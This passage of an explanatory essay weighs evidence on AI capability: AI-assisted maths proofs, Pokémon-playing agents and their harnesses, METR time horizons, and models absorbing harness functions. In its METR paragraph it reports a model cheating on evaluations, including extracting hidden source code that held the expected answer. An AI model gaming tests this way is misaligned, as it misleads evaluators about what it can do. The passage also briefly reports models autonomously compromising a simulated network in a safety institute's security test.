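Computing power was another large contribution. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars". That much money pays for a longer search, but it doesn't supply mathematical ideas as a hint does. It does mean that the achievement belongs to a system with thousands of agents and doesn't show what one copy of the model would do with the same prompt.

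### The dispute over credit

About 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced related results obtained with several companies' models. They proved that solutions to the Euler equations can blow up under a smooth force. The rumours OpenAI had heard were about their work, and OpenAI acknowledges that they proved this result first.

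Both efforts owed a great deal to two other mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, most researchers looked for blowups with computer simulations, while these two built them by hand from an infinite series of layers. Each layer was a well-behaved solution, but the layers together produced a blowup. By 2023 the two had done this for a version of the Euler equations, but adding up the layers made the outside force too rough for the prize problem. The AI-assisted teams found ways to keep the force smooth. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

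A more serious accusation would be that OpenAI's agents resembled Jones at the chessboard. Buckmaster had used OpenAI's coding tool during his project, and Quanta Magazine reports that he appeared to suggest that OpenAI's researchers or agents might have benefited from that work. According to Scientific American, he alleges that OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck would not answer when asked whether the model's training involved user data.

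OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw Buckmaster and Alpöge's work before its release. The company considers it unlikely, but cannot rule out, that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. The dates are consistent with this possibility, since the pair had a Lean-verified Euler proof by 22 August and OpenAI began training the new model on 28 August.

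Even if the model learned from Buckmaster and Alpöge's work, copying could not explain the whole result. They had an unverified proof for a somewhat easier version of the Navier–Stokes equations but none for the full equations, and OpenAI's agents proved a different Euler result from theirs. The dispute matters much more for who deserves recognition than for whether an AI system can produce a proof that no person had.

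According to Scientific American, some mathematicians also thought that a proof with an outside force solved the problem through a loophole. If so, the people who wrote the official problem in 2000 had unintentionally made it easier by allowing a force. That concern matters much less since November, when Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof of blowup without a force. Their proof also has a computer-checkable version.

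### Algorithms with statements about who did what

Computer scientists now often describe in their papers how people and AI divided the work. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. Any algorithm has to look at each of the m links, so the best possible running time is proportional to m. A randomized algorithm reached this limit in 1995. The best proven time for a non-random algorithm was longer by a factor that grows extraordinarily slowly, and for decades nobody could remove that factor.

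In November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*. They used GPT-6.2 Astra, and Scott Aaronson's blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", with "minimal human intellectual intervention". They describe their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying the result.

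This is the researchers' own account, but researchers usually have more reason to exaggerate their own contribution than a model's. "Minimal" could still include a well-chosen question or a timely suggestion. The full prompts would be the best evidence of how much the researchers contributed.

| Question | FunSearch's card problem | Navier–Stokes | Minimum spanning tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the problem? | People | People | People, who had left it open for decades |
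| Who split it into steps? | People wrote all but one function | Staff assigned versions and easier problems; agents did the rest | Little human input, by the authors' account |
| Who wrote the hints? | People, through the surrounding program | Staff passed on the agents' own results | Little human input, by the authors' account |
| Who supplied the verifier? | People wrote the evaluator | Lean, an existing general tool, though people must confirm that the formal statement is the right one | The authors checked the proof |
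| Who selected the output? | The evaluator | Staff directed the search; Lean checked the proof | The authors |
| Would the setup work elsewhere? | Yes, with a new evaluator and usually a new program | It also solved the Euler problem | The model is general-purpose |

In other papers from the same month, people contributed more. The key ideas in *Faster graphic matroid parity* (2026) came from its human author and beat the previous running time of n·m for a network with n points and m links. GPT-6 Astra found a further improvement after the paper was written. For 1,000 points and 100,000 links, ignoring constants and logarithms, the formulas give 100 million steps for the previous method, about 25 million for the author's method and 13 million with Astra's idea.

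*Finding and Certifying Weighted Minimum Cuts with Cut Queries* (2026) is about finding the set of links with the smallest total weight whose removal splits a network in two. Its author had proved a bound for networks in which every pair of points is linked, and gave the proof to Astra, which produced a bound of the same form for all networks. For another result, the author gave Astra an approach inspired by a conversation with a colleague. Astra quickly worked out part of it and identified the remaining obstacle.

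Sometimes the model finds the better question, as *A Low-Diameter Nash-Williams–Tutte Theorem* (2026) illustrates. The researchers had shown how to find slightly fewer than k trees with certain properties, and asked Astra whether they could improve the result. Astra suggested that all k trees were possible and outlined an approach. The researchers then developed a proof with a substantially different structure. An audit would need to examine both who first proposed the theorem and how the final proof was developed to identify Astra's contribution and the researchers'.

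### Human scientists also start from other people's work

If using earlier ideas disqualified a result, few human achievements would count. Buckmaster and Alpöge built on the same layered method as OpenAI's agents, so anyone who gives the agents less credit for that reason has to give Buckmaster and Alpöge less credit too. Scientists also work on problems that others have chosen. The mathematician Terence Tao calls the Millennium problems "lighthouses" that attract scientists' efforts, according to Smithsonian Magazine. When a colleague's remark leads to a theorem, the person who proves it still gets credit for the proof.

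When a problem is open, a system's designers also can't give it the simplest kind of help, which is to write in the solution. Chollet's engineer could do this for an IQ question because the engineer had already solved it, but no proof existed for anyone at OpenAI to write in.

The clearest case for this reply involved almost no human design. In 1946, Paul Erdős conjectured that among n points in a plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart can grow only barely faster than n. An OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026. Aaronson writes that the disproof seems to have taken a single attempt. The researcher Lijie Chen simply gave the model the problem, and after some time it produced an argument of several pages, which human experts found to be correct. The mathematician Will Sawin then improved the construction to give about n^1.014 pairs.

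Aaronson adds the caveats that people hear less about the hundreds of other problems the model failed to solve, and that human mathematicians had spent most of their time trying to prove Erdős right, which left the counterexample for someone else to find. The failures matter for a claim about reliability, since one success in several hundred attempts would make the model a poor choice for any particular problem. They don't weaken the evidence that a model can have a new mathematical idea, because choosing which success to announce doesn't produce the argument, and a valid proof of several pages is not a lucky guess.

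### Where the objection still holds

The objection remains strong when a harness contains a solution to the task. The program that replays human moves in ARC-AGI-3 is close to Block's machine, and people gave MAKER both its strategy and the division of its task into single moves. A high score in such a setup is good evidence that the system can do that task, but it is little evidence of how the system would perform if the task changed and the designers were not there to change the harness.

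People also still do much of the work of defining success. FunSearch needed someone to invent a score, and OpenAI's agents received a problem that mathematicians had stated precisely. Many research questions start with neither a score nor a precise statement. The results in mathematics therefore refute the claim that AI can only carry out steps that people have already worked out, but they give little support to the claim that it could run a research programme from start to finish.

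Training data, the other source of skill Chollet identified, is much harder to audit than a harness. Researchers can read a prompt or remove a hint, but outsiders usually cannot inspect what a company trained its model on, let alone retrain the model without part of it. In 2019, Chollet compared deep-learning systems to lookup tables that match new cases to similar old ones, and argued that they needed dense coverage of a task to perform well. That description is hard to reconcile with AI systems solving famous open problems, which had no existing solutions to train on. But training data can include most of the ingredients of a new proof, and readers can't tell from a correct proof how much the model added.

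## Agents observed over long runs

Viewers of a live stream can watch a system make every move, including the kind of work that a finished proof mostly leaves out. Since early 2025, the best-known of these streams have shown language models playing Pokémon, sometimes for months. They are directly relevant to the claims that AI cannot remember and cannot act on its own.

*Pokémon Red* and *Pokémon Blue* are nearly identical. The player explores towns, caves and mazes, earns eight badges by beating gym leaders, and then faces a final series of opponents, the Elite Four. An item found in one place often opens the way somewhere else much later, so the player has a lot to remember.

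### The first runs by Claude and Gemini

David Hershey of Anthropic runs the Claude stream, which began with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Joel Z, a software engineer unaffiliated with Google, later started one with Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* compares the two harnesses as of April 2025. Claude saw a coordinate grid over each screen, and a tool could walk its character to any valid spot on the screen. Gemini had more detailed text labels and a text map. It could also use a second copy of Gemini to plan routes, even across a whole map if the character had already explored it.

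Gemini had got nearly twice as far in Pokémon as Claude, using about 68,000 actions to Claude's 215,000. According to TechRadar's *I'm a massive Pokémon fan and now I'm obsessed with AI models*, Gemini had all eight badges, while Claude's best attempt had ended with three. Gemini finished the game in May 2025.

Joel Z said that this did not show Gemini to be the better player. He was still changing the harness during the run. When Gemini was stuck in a maze, he told it to stay on that floor and solve it, but it left anyway. He then added the route planner, which got it through. When viewers asked whether such help was cheating, he answered that the project was still in development. That is a fair answer, but it means that Gemini finished the game together with its harness and a developer who removed obstacles as they appeared.

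The harnesses mattered a great deal at that stage. *Research Notes* describes a trial of Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 in the same basic harness. All three had trouble getting out of the bedroom where the game begins.

### Months in one building

Later Claude models got much further before getting stuck. *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokemon* follows three of them through *Pokémon Red*. Claude Opus 4.5 reached the Silph Co. office building in 29,000 steps, then took more than 50,000 inside it. It needed a key card that was lying on the floor, but it treated items on the ground as worthless and usually failed to notice them. It eventually picked up the card for no apparent reason. A mansion later in the game took another 112,000 steps because the model could not work out which switches moved which barriers.

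Opus 4.6 covered the same ground far faster and reached Victory Road, the last cave, in about 30,000 steps. There it had to push boulders onto floor switches, and it was stuck for months. The post attributes this to poor eyesight. A viewer disagreed in a comment, saying that Opus 4.6 could see that the switch tiles looked different but often dismissed them as items or decorations. The viewer also recalled that the model once wrote a note describing what a switch looked like, which helped with later puzzles until it deleted the note while tidying its files.

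The failure could have come from vision, reasoning or memory, and people who had watched the same stream disagreed about which. Opus 4.7 finished the game in May 2026, but that doesn't settle the question because several things had changed at once. The model had better vision, and the harness now let it zoom in on the screen, save screenshots and press more buttons in one step. Hershey had also removed some help over time, including a second copy of Claude that criticised the first one's play. The zoom tool was probably not decisive, since Opus 4.7 could see the switches without it. Running the older models in the new harness would help separate the other explanations, but nobody reports having done so.

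### Why the numbers mislead

GPT-5 finished *Pokémon Red* in 6,470 steps and o3 in 18,184, according to TechRadar's *GPT-5 just completed Pokémon Red in a new world-record time*. Opus 4.5 spent 112,000 steps in one mansion. These differences may not reflect equally large gaps between the companies' models, because a step is one round of the harness, and the harness determines how much can happen in a round. If a model can queue ten button presses per step, the same route can take a tenth as many steps. Opus 4.7 used fewer steps than Opus 4.6, but one commenter suspects that it pressed more buttons to make the same progress.

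Chance also affects these results, most of which come from single runs. Gemini once failed a section because its bag was full and it couldn't accept an item it needed. Earlier Claude models had lost progress by using the move Dig to escape from caves, but Opus 4.7 happened to throw away an item that teaches it. *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* estimates that a rigorous test would need at least ten full playthroughs, which might take a year.

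The models' training data also includes material about the game. Gemini's first run got past one city partly because the model had memorised where the exit was. Qingze Hu's *I replicated the vision only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* examines a later Claude model, Fable 5, playing *Pokémon FireRed*, a remake of *Red*. In a follow-up, *The Brave Wanderer*, Hu reports that the model wrote down "Oak's Parcel", an item it would need, 141 turns before it appeared in the game. The model was recalling a walkthrough from its training data, which a viewer could easily mistake for planning. The models seem to have memorised few solutions to individual puzzles, though, so walkthroughs don't account for everything. OpenAI also cites a demonstration in which GPT-5.6 Sol, in the Codex harness, beat a randomised challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, which came out after the model's training data ends and so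 could not have been in it.

A completed run shows that the system, as configured for that run, could finish the game, but not how often it would succeed or which part of it was responsible.

### Finishing with less help

A change in the harness can still be informative when it makes the task harder. If a system succeeds after someone has removed the map, the map was not essential to that success. Since 2025, models have finished the games with fewer and fewer aids:

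| Run | What the harness supplied |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, *Blue*, May 2025 | Detailed labels, a text map, a route-planning helper, and repairs during the run |
| Gemini, *Blue*, spring 2026 | No map, ready-made helpers or data on which tiles are passable; the model could write its own Python scripts |
| Claude Opus 4.7, *Red*, May 2026 | Memory files, marked walkable tiles, zoom and saved screenshots |
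| GPT-5.6 Sol, *FireRed*, by July 2026 | Vision only |
| Claude Fable 5, *FireRed*, 2026 | Screenshots only, with no maps, navigation aids or extra game data |

In the announcement that Hu quotes, Anthropic says that earlier Claude models struggled with *FireRed* even when they had helpful tools. The vision-only runs refute the claim that language models can finish such a game only if software reads the screen and plans the routes for them. They don't show that a bare model can do it, because "vision-only" describes how the model perceives the game, and such a harness may still store notes. In *Fable 5 Plays Pokémon Sapphire Vision-Only*, Hu gave the model a blank page on which to write its own manual during a run of 2,000 decisions, which took just over seven hours and cost about $94.

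### How a memory store works

A memory store is usually a set of text files outside the model. It holds the notes μ_t in the loop that Zhang and colleagues describe, and two operations connect it to the model's observation o_t and output y_t:

r_t = Retrieve(μ_t, o_t)
μ_{t+1} = Write(μ_t, y_t)

The harness, or the model through a tool, fetches some notes r_t and puts them in the prompt. The model's output may include a new note, which the harness saves. When the note files get too long, the model summarises or deletes some of them. Only the notes change from step to step, and the weights stay the same throughout the run.

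This arrangement can work well over long gaps. In a game area called the Safari Zone, Opus 4.5 left behind an item that it needed to trade for an important move. Much later, when it could not progress without the move, it used its notes to return quickly to the item.

Each operation can also go wrong. In the mansion, Opus 4.5 kept writing down mistaken conclusions about the switches, and a false note can mislead the model every time the model rereads it. Opus 4.6 lost its note about the switches when summarising, if the viewer remembers correctly. Retrieval fails when the right information was never saved. Saved screenshots help because they can preserve details that the model did not write down. Opus 4.7 walked past a Pokémon Center, where players heal their team, because it mistook the building for a shop. When it later found the real shop, it looked at its saved screenshot and realised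 its mistake.

### Whether notes count as learning

Sceptics reply that keeping notes is not the same as learning. Like Patel's saxophone student, a model with notes has instructions but no practice. The Pokémon runs offer some support for this. After tens of thousands of steps in the office building, Opus 4.5 was apparently no better at noticing items on the floor than when it arrived. A child who played for that long would almost certainly have learned to recognise them. Claude's vision improved when Anthropic released models with new weights. As far as anyone can tell, playing the game did not improve it.

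Defenders of memory stores can answer that learning is a lasting change in behaviour that results from experience, and that notes produce such changes. Opus 4.7 solved some boulder puzzles several times, using its notes to solve them efficiently after the first time. After losing a close match against the final opponent, it remembered to buy healing items before trying again. If Otto's notebook counts as his memory, it would be odd to deny that these systems remember.

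Notes can even hold some skills, because a note can be a program. A route-finding script that Gemini writes once will work just as well the hundredth time, and running it takes no practice. Gitpedia's *Continual harness* describes a system by Karten and colleagues (2026) that goes further by revising its own harness during play, a job Joel Z did by hand.

The reply refutes the claim that AI systems cannot remember, but the sceptics are right on the narrower point that a system with frozen weights can keep only what it can write to a file and use when it reads the file again. A location or an algorithm is easy to write down. The skill of recognising a faint tile at a glance is much harder to record, although a saved picture may help. Notes also take up room in the context window, and deleting the file erases the improvement. Training would put the improvement into the weights, where the model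 could use it without looking anything up.

Researchers could test a model's notes the way they test harnesses, by moving them to a new task. If notes from one game help the model in a new game of the same type, the system has extracted something more general than facts about the first game.

### How METR chooses a harness

A Pokémon stream can run for weeks while the character walks in circles, so running time is a poor measure of autonomy. METR measures the difficulty of the tasks that an agent completes instead. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, difficulty is the time t that a human expert needs. METR fits a curve to an agent's results, which has roughly the form

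P(success) = 1 / [1 + (t/H)^β]

where β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. H is the *time horizon*, the length of task at which the agent succeeds half the time. GPT-5's was about two hours and 17 minutes. That doesn't mean it worked for that long, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

METR chooses the agent's harness on a small set of development tasks, where it also fixes failures unrelated to the model's ability. It then measures the horizon on a separate, larger set, which guards against tuning the harness to the test.

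Critics have suspected that METR's simple harnesses understate what models can do with the companies' own products. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested this with two models. Claude Opus 4.5 ran in Claude Code and in ReAct, the simple loop. GPT-5 ran in Codex and in Triframe, where copies of the model propose several actions, other copies rate them, and the harness carries out the best. When METR resampled the results many times, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference between harnesses was statistically significant.

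The company harnesses may have performed worse because their makers designed them to work with a person. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering to do more, although no user was there. METR also describes its connections to both harnesses as rough. Given the comparison, Claude Code and Codex are unlikely to have a large hidden advantage for those two models, but this may not hold for later ones. Claude Opus 5, for instance, solved nearly twice as many Terminal-Bench tasks in one harness as in another.

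For GPT-5.6 Sol, the scoring rule created more uncertainty than the harness did. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested in the ReAct harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR does not consider any of these figures robust. It adds that the prompts in a harness may affect how often a model cheats, so the cheating can't be attributed to the weights alone.

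Most of METR's original tasks have answers that software can check. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations for METR's staff to judge, and the staff found none of them useful. Similarly, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on the everyday work of the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. These results support the sceptical claim that current systems can't yet take over such jobs unattended. A lack of feedback may be part of the reason, as with the research papers that Kapoor and colleagues' reviewers rejected.

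### A network test without human help

In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported a much clearer success. It had built a simulated company network, Zero Energy, to test whether models could find their own way to compromise it. The network had stronger security than the institute's earlier ones, and its designers had not planted a way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded without human help in every run they completed. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 out of 11, with its twelfth run stopped by an unrelated technical problem. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every run.

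Repeated runs make this stronger evidence than a single finished game. If the true success rate were under about 78%, the chance of twelve successes in twelve independent attempts would be below 5%. If the older model failed in the same setup, the harness and starting conditions were not enough to produce a success, and the newer models made the difference. The test doesn't show how much the harness contributed, since that would require running the same model in a different harness.

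The conditions also limit how far the result applies to real networks. The institute switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, so the runs don't show what the public versions would do. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Its fastest run took five hours and 18 minutes. Under those conditions, the claim that AI cannot carry out a long task on its own is false of this system. People still chose the goal, and an alert defender might have interrupted the attack at any point during the run.

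## Harness functions that later models learned to do themselves

Developers removed the maps and route planners from the Pokémon harnesses as newer models learned to manage without them. Models have also learned to perform more general harness functions. *Absorption* occurs when a trained model takes over a function that its harness used to perform. Because of absorption, "the model cannot do this without outside help" can be true of one model and false of its successor.

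### Step-by-step reasoning

Chain of thought began in 2022 as a way of writing prompts. As *Agentic Large Language Models* describes, Jason Wei and colleagues put a few worked examples in the prompt to show the steps a model should take before answering. Users had to write new examples for each kind of problem, until Kojima and colleagues found that a general instruction to think step by step also worked. Neither method changed the model's weights, so whether a model reasoned in writing depended on the prompt.

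In 2024, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 to write out its reasoning without being asked. Prompts designed to elicit such reasoning have since lost most of their value. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) found that worked examples from a dataset made reasoning models significantly less accurate, while a general instruction to reason step by step helped only slightly. The paper suggests that the examples distract a model by making it adapt to their style and format. A test that still uses the 2022 examples may therefore understate a newer model's ability.

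Later models learned to start reasoning on their own and gained some skill at it, but they still have to write the steps down and read them back. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper reports that in March 2026 the latest base models, used without extra reasoning at test time, still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1, a set of grid puzzles from 2019 that take people about 30 seconds each.

### Tool calls

ReAct, the loop of reasoning and tool use, also began in 2022 as a way of prompting a model. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding harnesses, traces most current agents back to this loop. It credits Toolformer (2023) with showing that a model can learn to use tools. Toolformer's training text contained calls to tools such as a calculator at points where the result made the next words easier to predict.

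Companies now train models to use particular tools, and a model can work better with a tool it was trained on than with a specially designed one. The best setup in bloop's *Scoring 71% on SWE-bench Verified in half the steps* removed custom tools and left Claude 4 Sonnet with two tools that Anthropic had trained it to use.

Models have also taken over some decisions about what to do with the results of tool calls. In a simple harness, every result goes into the model's context. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* describes giving Claude a tool for running code, so that Claude can write a program that makes several calls, filters the results and returns only what Claude needs. The harness still runs the program, but Claude decides how to combine the calls.

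### Context management

*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) used a fixed rule to keep long histories short. Its harness shortened each result from the computer to one line once five newer results had come in, whether or not the older one still mattered. GPT-4 Turbo solved 18.0% of 300 programming tasks with this rule and 15.0% with the full history.

OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (November 2025) introduced the company's first model "natively trained" to work across several context windows through compaction. In internal tests, the model sometimes worked on one task for more than 24 hours.

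*Training Composer for longer horizons*, by Cassano and Rush, describes such training for Composer, Cursor's coding model. When the history reaches a set length, the harness prompts the model to summarize it. At the end of the task, the training reward applies to everything the model wrote, including the summaries, so the model becomes more likely to write summaries that preserve the important details.

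Cursor compared the summaries its Composer model was trained to write with those produced using a carefully written prompt thousands of tokens long. The long prompt produced summaries averaging more than 5,000 tokens. Composer's prompt was little more than "Please summarize the conversation", and its summaries were about 1,000 tokens long. On Cursor's own benchmark, the trained summaries halved the error that compaction caused.

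It is hard for a model to learn which details to keep in a summary, because leaving one out may do no harm until much later. In *RECAP*, Jiang, Brbic and Moor (2026) therefore added a more direct training signal, also rewarding a small open model for summaries that led it to act as it would have with the full history. The model scored 4.6 percentage points higher on a web research benchmark and 4.3 points higher on SWE-bench Verified than it did when training rewarded only task success.

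| Function | Early version outside the model | Version in training | What the harness still does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | Worked examples in a prompt, 2022 | o1, 2024 | Runs the model repeatedly and limits the length |
| Tool calls | ReAct, 2022 | Toolformer, 2023, and later commercial models | Executes the call and returns the result |
| Context management | SWE-agent's trimming rule, 2024 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, 2025, and Composer, by 2026 | Triggers the summary and stores the history |

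### ARC Prize's prediction

ARC Prize expects the best general harness ideas to keep moving from independent research into companies' own harnesses and then into their models. It bases this prediction on the history of chain of thought. In its account, chain of thought started as an outside harness that DeepMind researchers put around GPT-3. OpenAI then developed the idea internally under the names Q* and Strawberry, and released the result as o1.

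A possible second example comes from ARC-AGI-2, the harder successor to the 2019 puzzles. In December 2025, ARC Prize reported that the best commercial model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6% at $2.20 per task. A harness from the company Poetiq had Gemini 3 Pro refine its answers and scored 54% at $30 per task. Claude Opus 4.6 later scored between 69% and 75%, according to IntuitionLabs.

The new model scored higher than the old model did with its harness, but this doesn't show that it had learned Poetiq's method. ARC Prize suspects that companies' training data, by accident or design, covers its older puzzles densely. During one test, Gemini 3 used the benchmark's standard numbering of colours, which the prompt hadn't mentioned. Training on many similar puzzles could raise a model's score without teaching it to refine its answers.

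ARC Prize predicts that ideas will move "behind the model API layer", the interface through which customers use a model. This prediction is also hard to check from outside, because a company could put a function there by training the model or by running a harness on its own servers, and customers might see no difference. Experiments such as RECAP give clearer evidence that models can absorb harness functions, because the researchers changed the model's weights.

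### From SWE-agent to about a hundred lines of code

The best-documented case is coding. Yang and colleagues built SWE-agent because language models in 2024 had trouble with an ordinary command line, which had no simple command for changing a few lines of a file and gave no warning when an edit broke the program. SWE-agent added search commands, a viewer that showed 100 lines at a time, and an editor that rejected changes with syntax errors.

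On the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, GPT-4 Turbo solved 33 (11.0%) with a plain command line and 54 (18.0%) in SWE-agent. The plain version's prompt included a worked demonstration; without it, the model solved only 22. The editor seems to have mattered most. When Yang and colleagues removed only the edit command, the score fell to 10.3%, about the level of the plain command line. A badly designed search command also lowered the score, from 15.7% with no search command to 12.0%, because it showed one result at a time and led the model to look through every match.

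The same team later released mini-SWE-agent, which has a core of about a hundred lines of Python and omits the special editor, viewer and search commands. According to the project's page, *mini-swe-agent*, much of the earlier harness is unnecessary now that models are more capable. With Gemini 3 Pro, mini-SWE-agent scored 74% on SWE-bench Verified. SWE-bench uses it for a separate leaderboard because models are easier to compare when they all run in the same minimal harness.

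The rise from 18% to 74% exaggerates the improvement to an unknown degree, because Lite and Verified contain different tasks. It is better to compare how much a richer harness helped in each period. A richer harness added 7 points to GPT-4 Turbo's score of 11%, while in Liu and Han's 2026 tests, Claude Code led mini-SWE-agent by an average of only 0.2 points. The tasks and harnesses also differed between these two comparisons, but the drop in benefit is large. It fits the team's explanation that newer models can do with ordinary commands what GPT-4 Turbo needed a special editor to do.

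Models have taken over only some of the harness's functions. Mini-SWE-agent still executes commands, returns their output and enforces limits on cost and steps. Commercial harnesses have also grown while the research harness shrank. Claude Code has 43 tools. Barbaste and colleagues studied harnesses that run to roughly four million lines of code, and concluded that the additional code mostly serves safety, recovery from failures, cost control and extensions rather than the task itself.

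### What developers removed and what they kept

Anthropic published an engineer's account of simplifying a harness for building whole applications. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early when it seemed to be running out of context, so the harness periodically cleared the context and started a fresh agent with written handover notes. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly didn't stop early, so the engineer removed these resets, which Anthropic described as "dead weight" in a later post.

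The next version of the harness had a planner, a builder that worked on one feature at a time in "sprints", and an evaluator that clicked through the finished program. The engineer first tried to simplify it with radical cuts, but could not reproduce the earlier results, and so began removing one part at a time. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 during this work. With the new model, the builder no longer needed the sprints and worked coherently for more than two hours without them.

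The planner stayed because, without it, the builder attempted a much simpler product. The evaluator stayed too, but made only a few checks at the end. On tasks that Opus 4.6 could do reliably alone, the evaluator was an unnecessary expense. On a harder task, building a music program, it found that users could not drag clips along the timeline and that the record button did not record.

The account is useful because it names the model upgrade that made each part unnecessary, but it relies on a few expensive runs and one person's judgement of the results. Anthropic would also benefit if readers believed its new models needed less help. Still, mathematicians' tools show a similar pattern. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that the system Pharos dropped several parts of an earlier system, Danus. It predicts that parts that make up for a model's weaknesses, such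 as detailed instructions, will disappear. Parts that divide work between agents or limit what each agent reads may last, since their value does not obviously depend on how strong the model is.

The Anthropic engineer expects the useful harnesses to change but not become fewer, because stronger models make more ambitious projects possible. If so, a harness may always improve results on the hardest tasks people attempt, even as models learn to do each function themselves.

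### Training a model to imitate its own harness

These histories don't settle whether a model, given enough training, can learn to do what any harness does. Gai, Block and Risteski (2026) tested this in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*. They put a small model in a harness and called the combination the teacher. They then trained a student network, the same size as the teacher's model, on written records of the teacher's work and tested it without the harness.

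One task was to write 64 brackets of four kinds so that every opening bracket has a matching closing bracket in the right order. For example, ( [ ] ) is valid and ( [ ) ] is not. The other was to solve Sokoban puzzles on a 5 × 5 grid by pushing one box onto a target. The researchers also tested each system on unfamiliar cases, where the kinds of bracket appeared with different frequencies or the puzzles tended to need longer solutions.

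One harness worked by backtracking. After the model proposed a step a from position s, a verifier estimated the chance V that the model would go on to a valid solution. The harness then took the step back with probability

p = max(ε, 1 − V(s, a)/V(s))

where ε is a small minimum. If a step cuts the chance of success from 80% to 20%, the harness takes it back three times out of four. The second harness, for Sokoban only, used A* search. It kept a list of positions and always explored the one with the lowest total of moves so far plus the distance from the box to the target. The model's job was to pick the two most promising moves from each position.

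With A* search, the teacher solved 99% of familiar puzzles and 98% of unfamiliar ones. Students that started from scratch did worse than the original model without a harness. Students that started from the original model stayed close to its score and far below the teacher's. This was true of both harnesses. Gai and colleagues tried up to twenty times as many records, longer training, different mixtures of ordinary solutions and records from unfamiliar puzzles, but a student of the same size never matched the teacher.

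They then changed three other things:

- *The size of the student.* Larger students did better on every task. With the backtracking harness, the largest overtook the teacher. With A* search, the gap shrank from 65 points to 13 but never closed.
- *The complexity of the harness.* A simpler harness for brackets deleted the last four whenever a verifier flagged a mistake. On familiar cases, the original model scored 94.7%, the student about 97% and the teacher with a perfect verifier 99.6%. On unfamiliar ones, the figures were 65%, 68% and 87%, so the student learned only a small part of what the harness added.
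- *The length of the reasoning trace.* A model learned to simplify arithmetic expressions in 20 steps. When training covered only the first few steps, it did far worse alone than in a harness that checked each step. When it covered 19 or all 20, the model alone matched the harness.

The arithmetic result is the most relevant to reasoning models. The harness had an oracle verifier that compared each step with the true solution, and a model that wrote out nearly all the steps did just as well without the verifier.

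Gai and colleagues explain the failures with a theorem about finding a route. In a city of one-way streets with N junctions, for example, a simple lookup shows whether a street leads directly from one junction to another. Finding out whether any route connects two distant junctions requires combining many lookups. A harness can do this by asking the model about one street at a time and keeping a list of the junctions it has reached. This takes at most N² questions, or a million for 1,000 junctions.

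The route problem is among the hardest in the class NL. A student with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC0, even if it writes a trace whose length grows logarithmically with the length of the input. So if TC0 does not contain all of NL, no such student can solve every route problem, however long it trains. This assumption is weaker than the one behind the five-book puzzle, because NL contains NC1.

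The theorem doesn't cover a model that can write a long trace. Finding a route is in P, so by Merrill and Sabharwal's result, a model can do it in a polynomial number of written steps. In the theorem's example, the model only does lookups, and the harness does all the searching. The theorem is therefore a good description of a harness that runs a search algorithm, but a poor one of an agent like Claude Code, where the model decides what to look for.

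The experiments also have a weakness that the theorem doesn't address. In one version of the backtracking harness, the verifier estimated V from a single trial when it produced the training records, but from 1,000 trials when the researchers tested the teacher. So the student learned from much noisier judgements than its teacher used in the test. This difference in noise cannot explain the A* results, which involved no such verifier.

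A larger experiment tested Qwen3-1.7B, with its reasoning switched off, on competition mathematics. The harness had copies of the model write separate solutions, then used further calls to combine them in a tree. The model solved about 31% of the problems alone and 43.6% with the harness, which used 85 calls. The best students of the same size levelled off near 36%, although they recovered most of the gain from smaller trees. A student with 4 billion weights outscored the teacher, but a larger model may simply be better at mathematics, so its score doesn't show that it learned the harness's procedure.

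Other training experiments have been more successful. In *Training with Harnesses* (2026), models trained with a harness did as well or better without it. On a legal task, putting the harness back could make results worse, because it retrieved similar cases that pointed to obvious but wrong charges. The harness's procedures were short, such as drafting an answer and then checking it, which fits Gai and colleagues' finding that simpler harnesses are easier for models to absorb.

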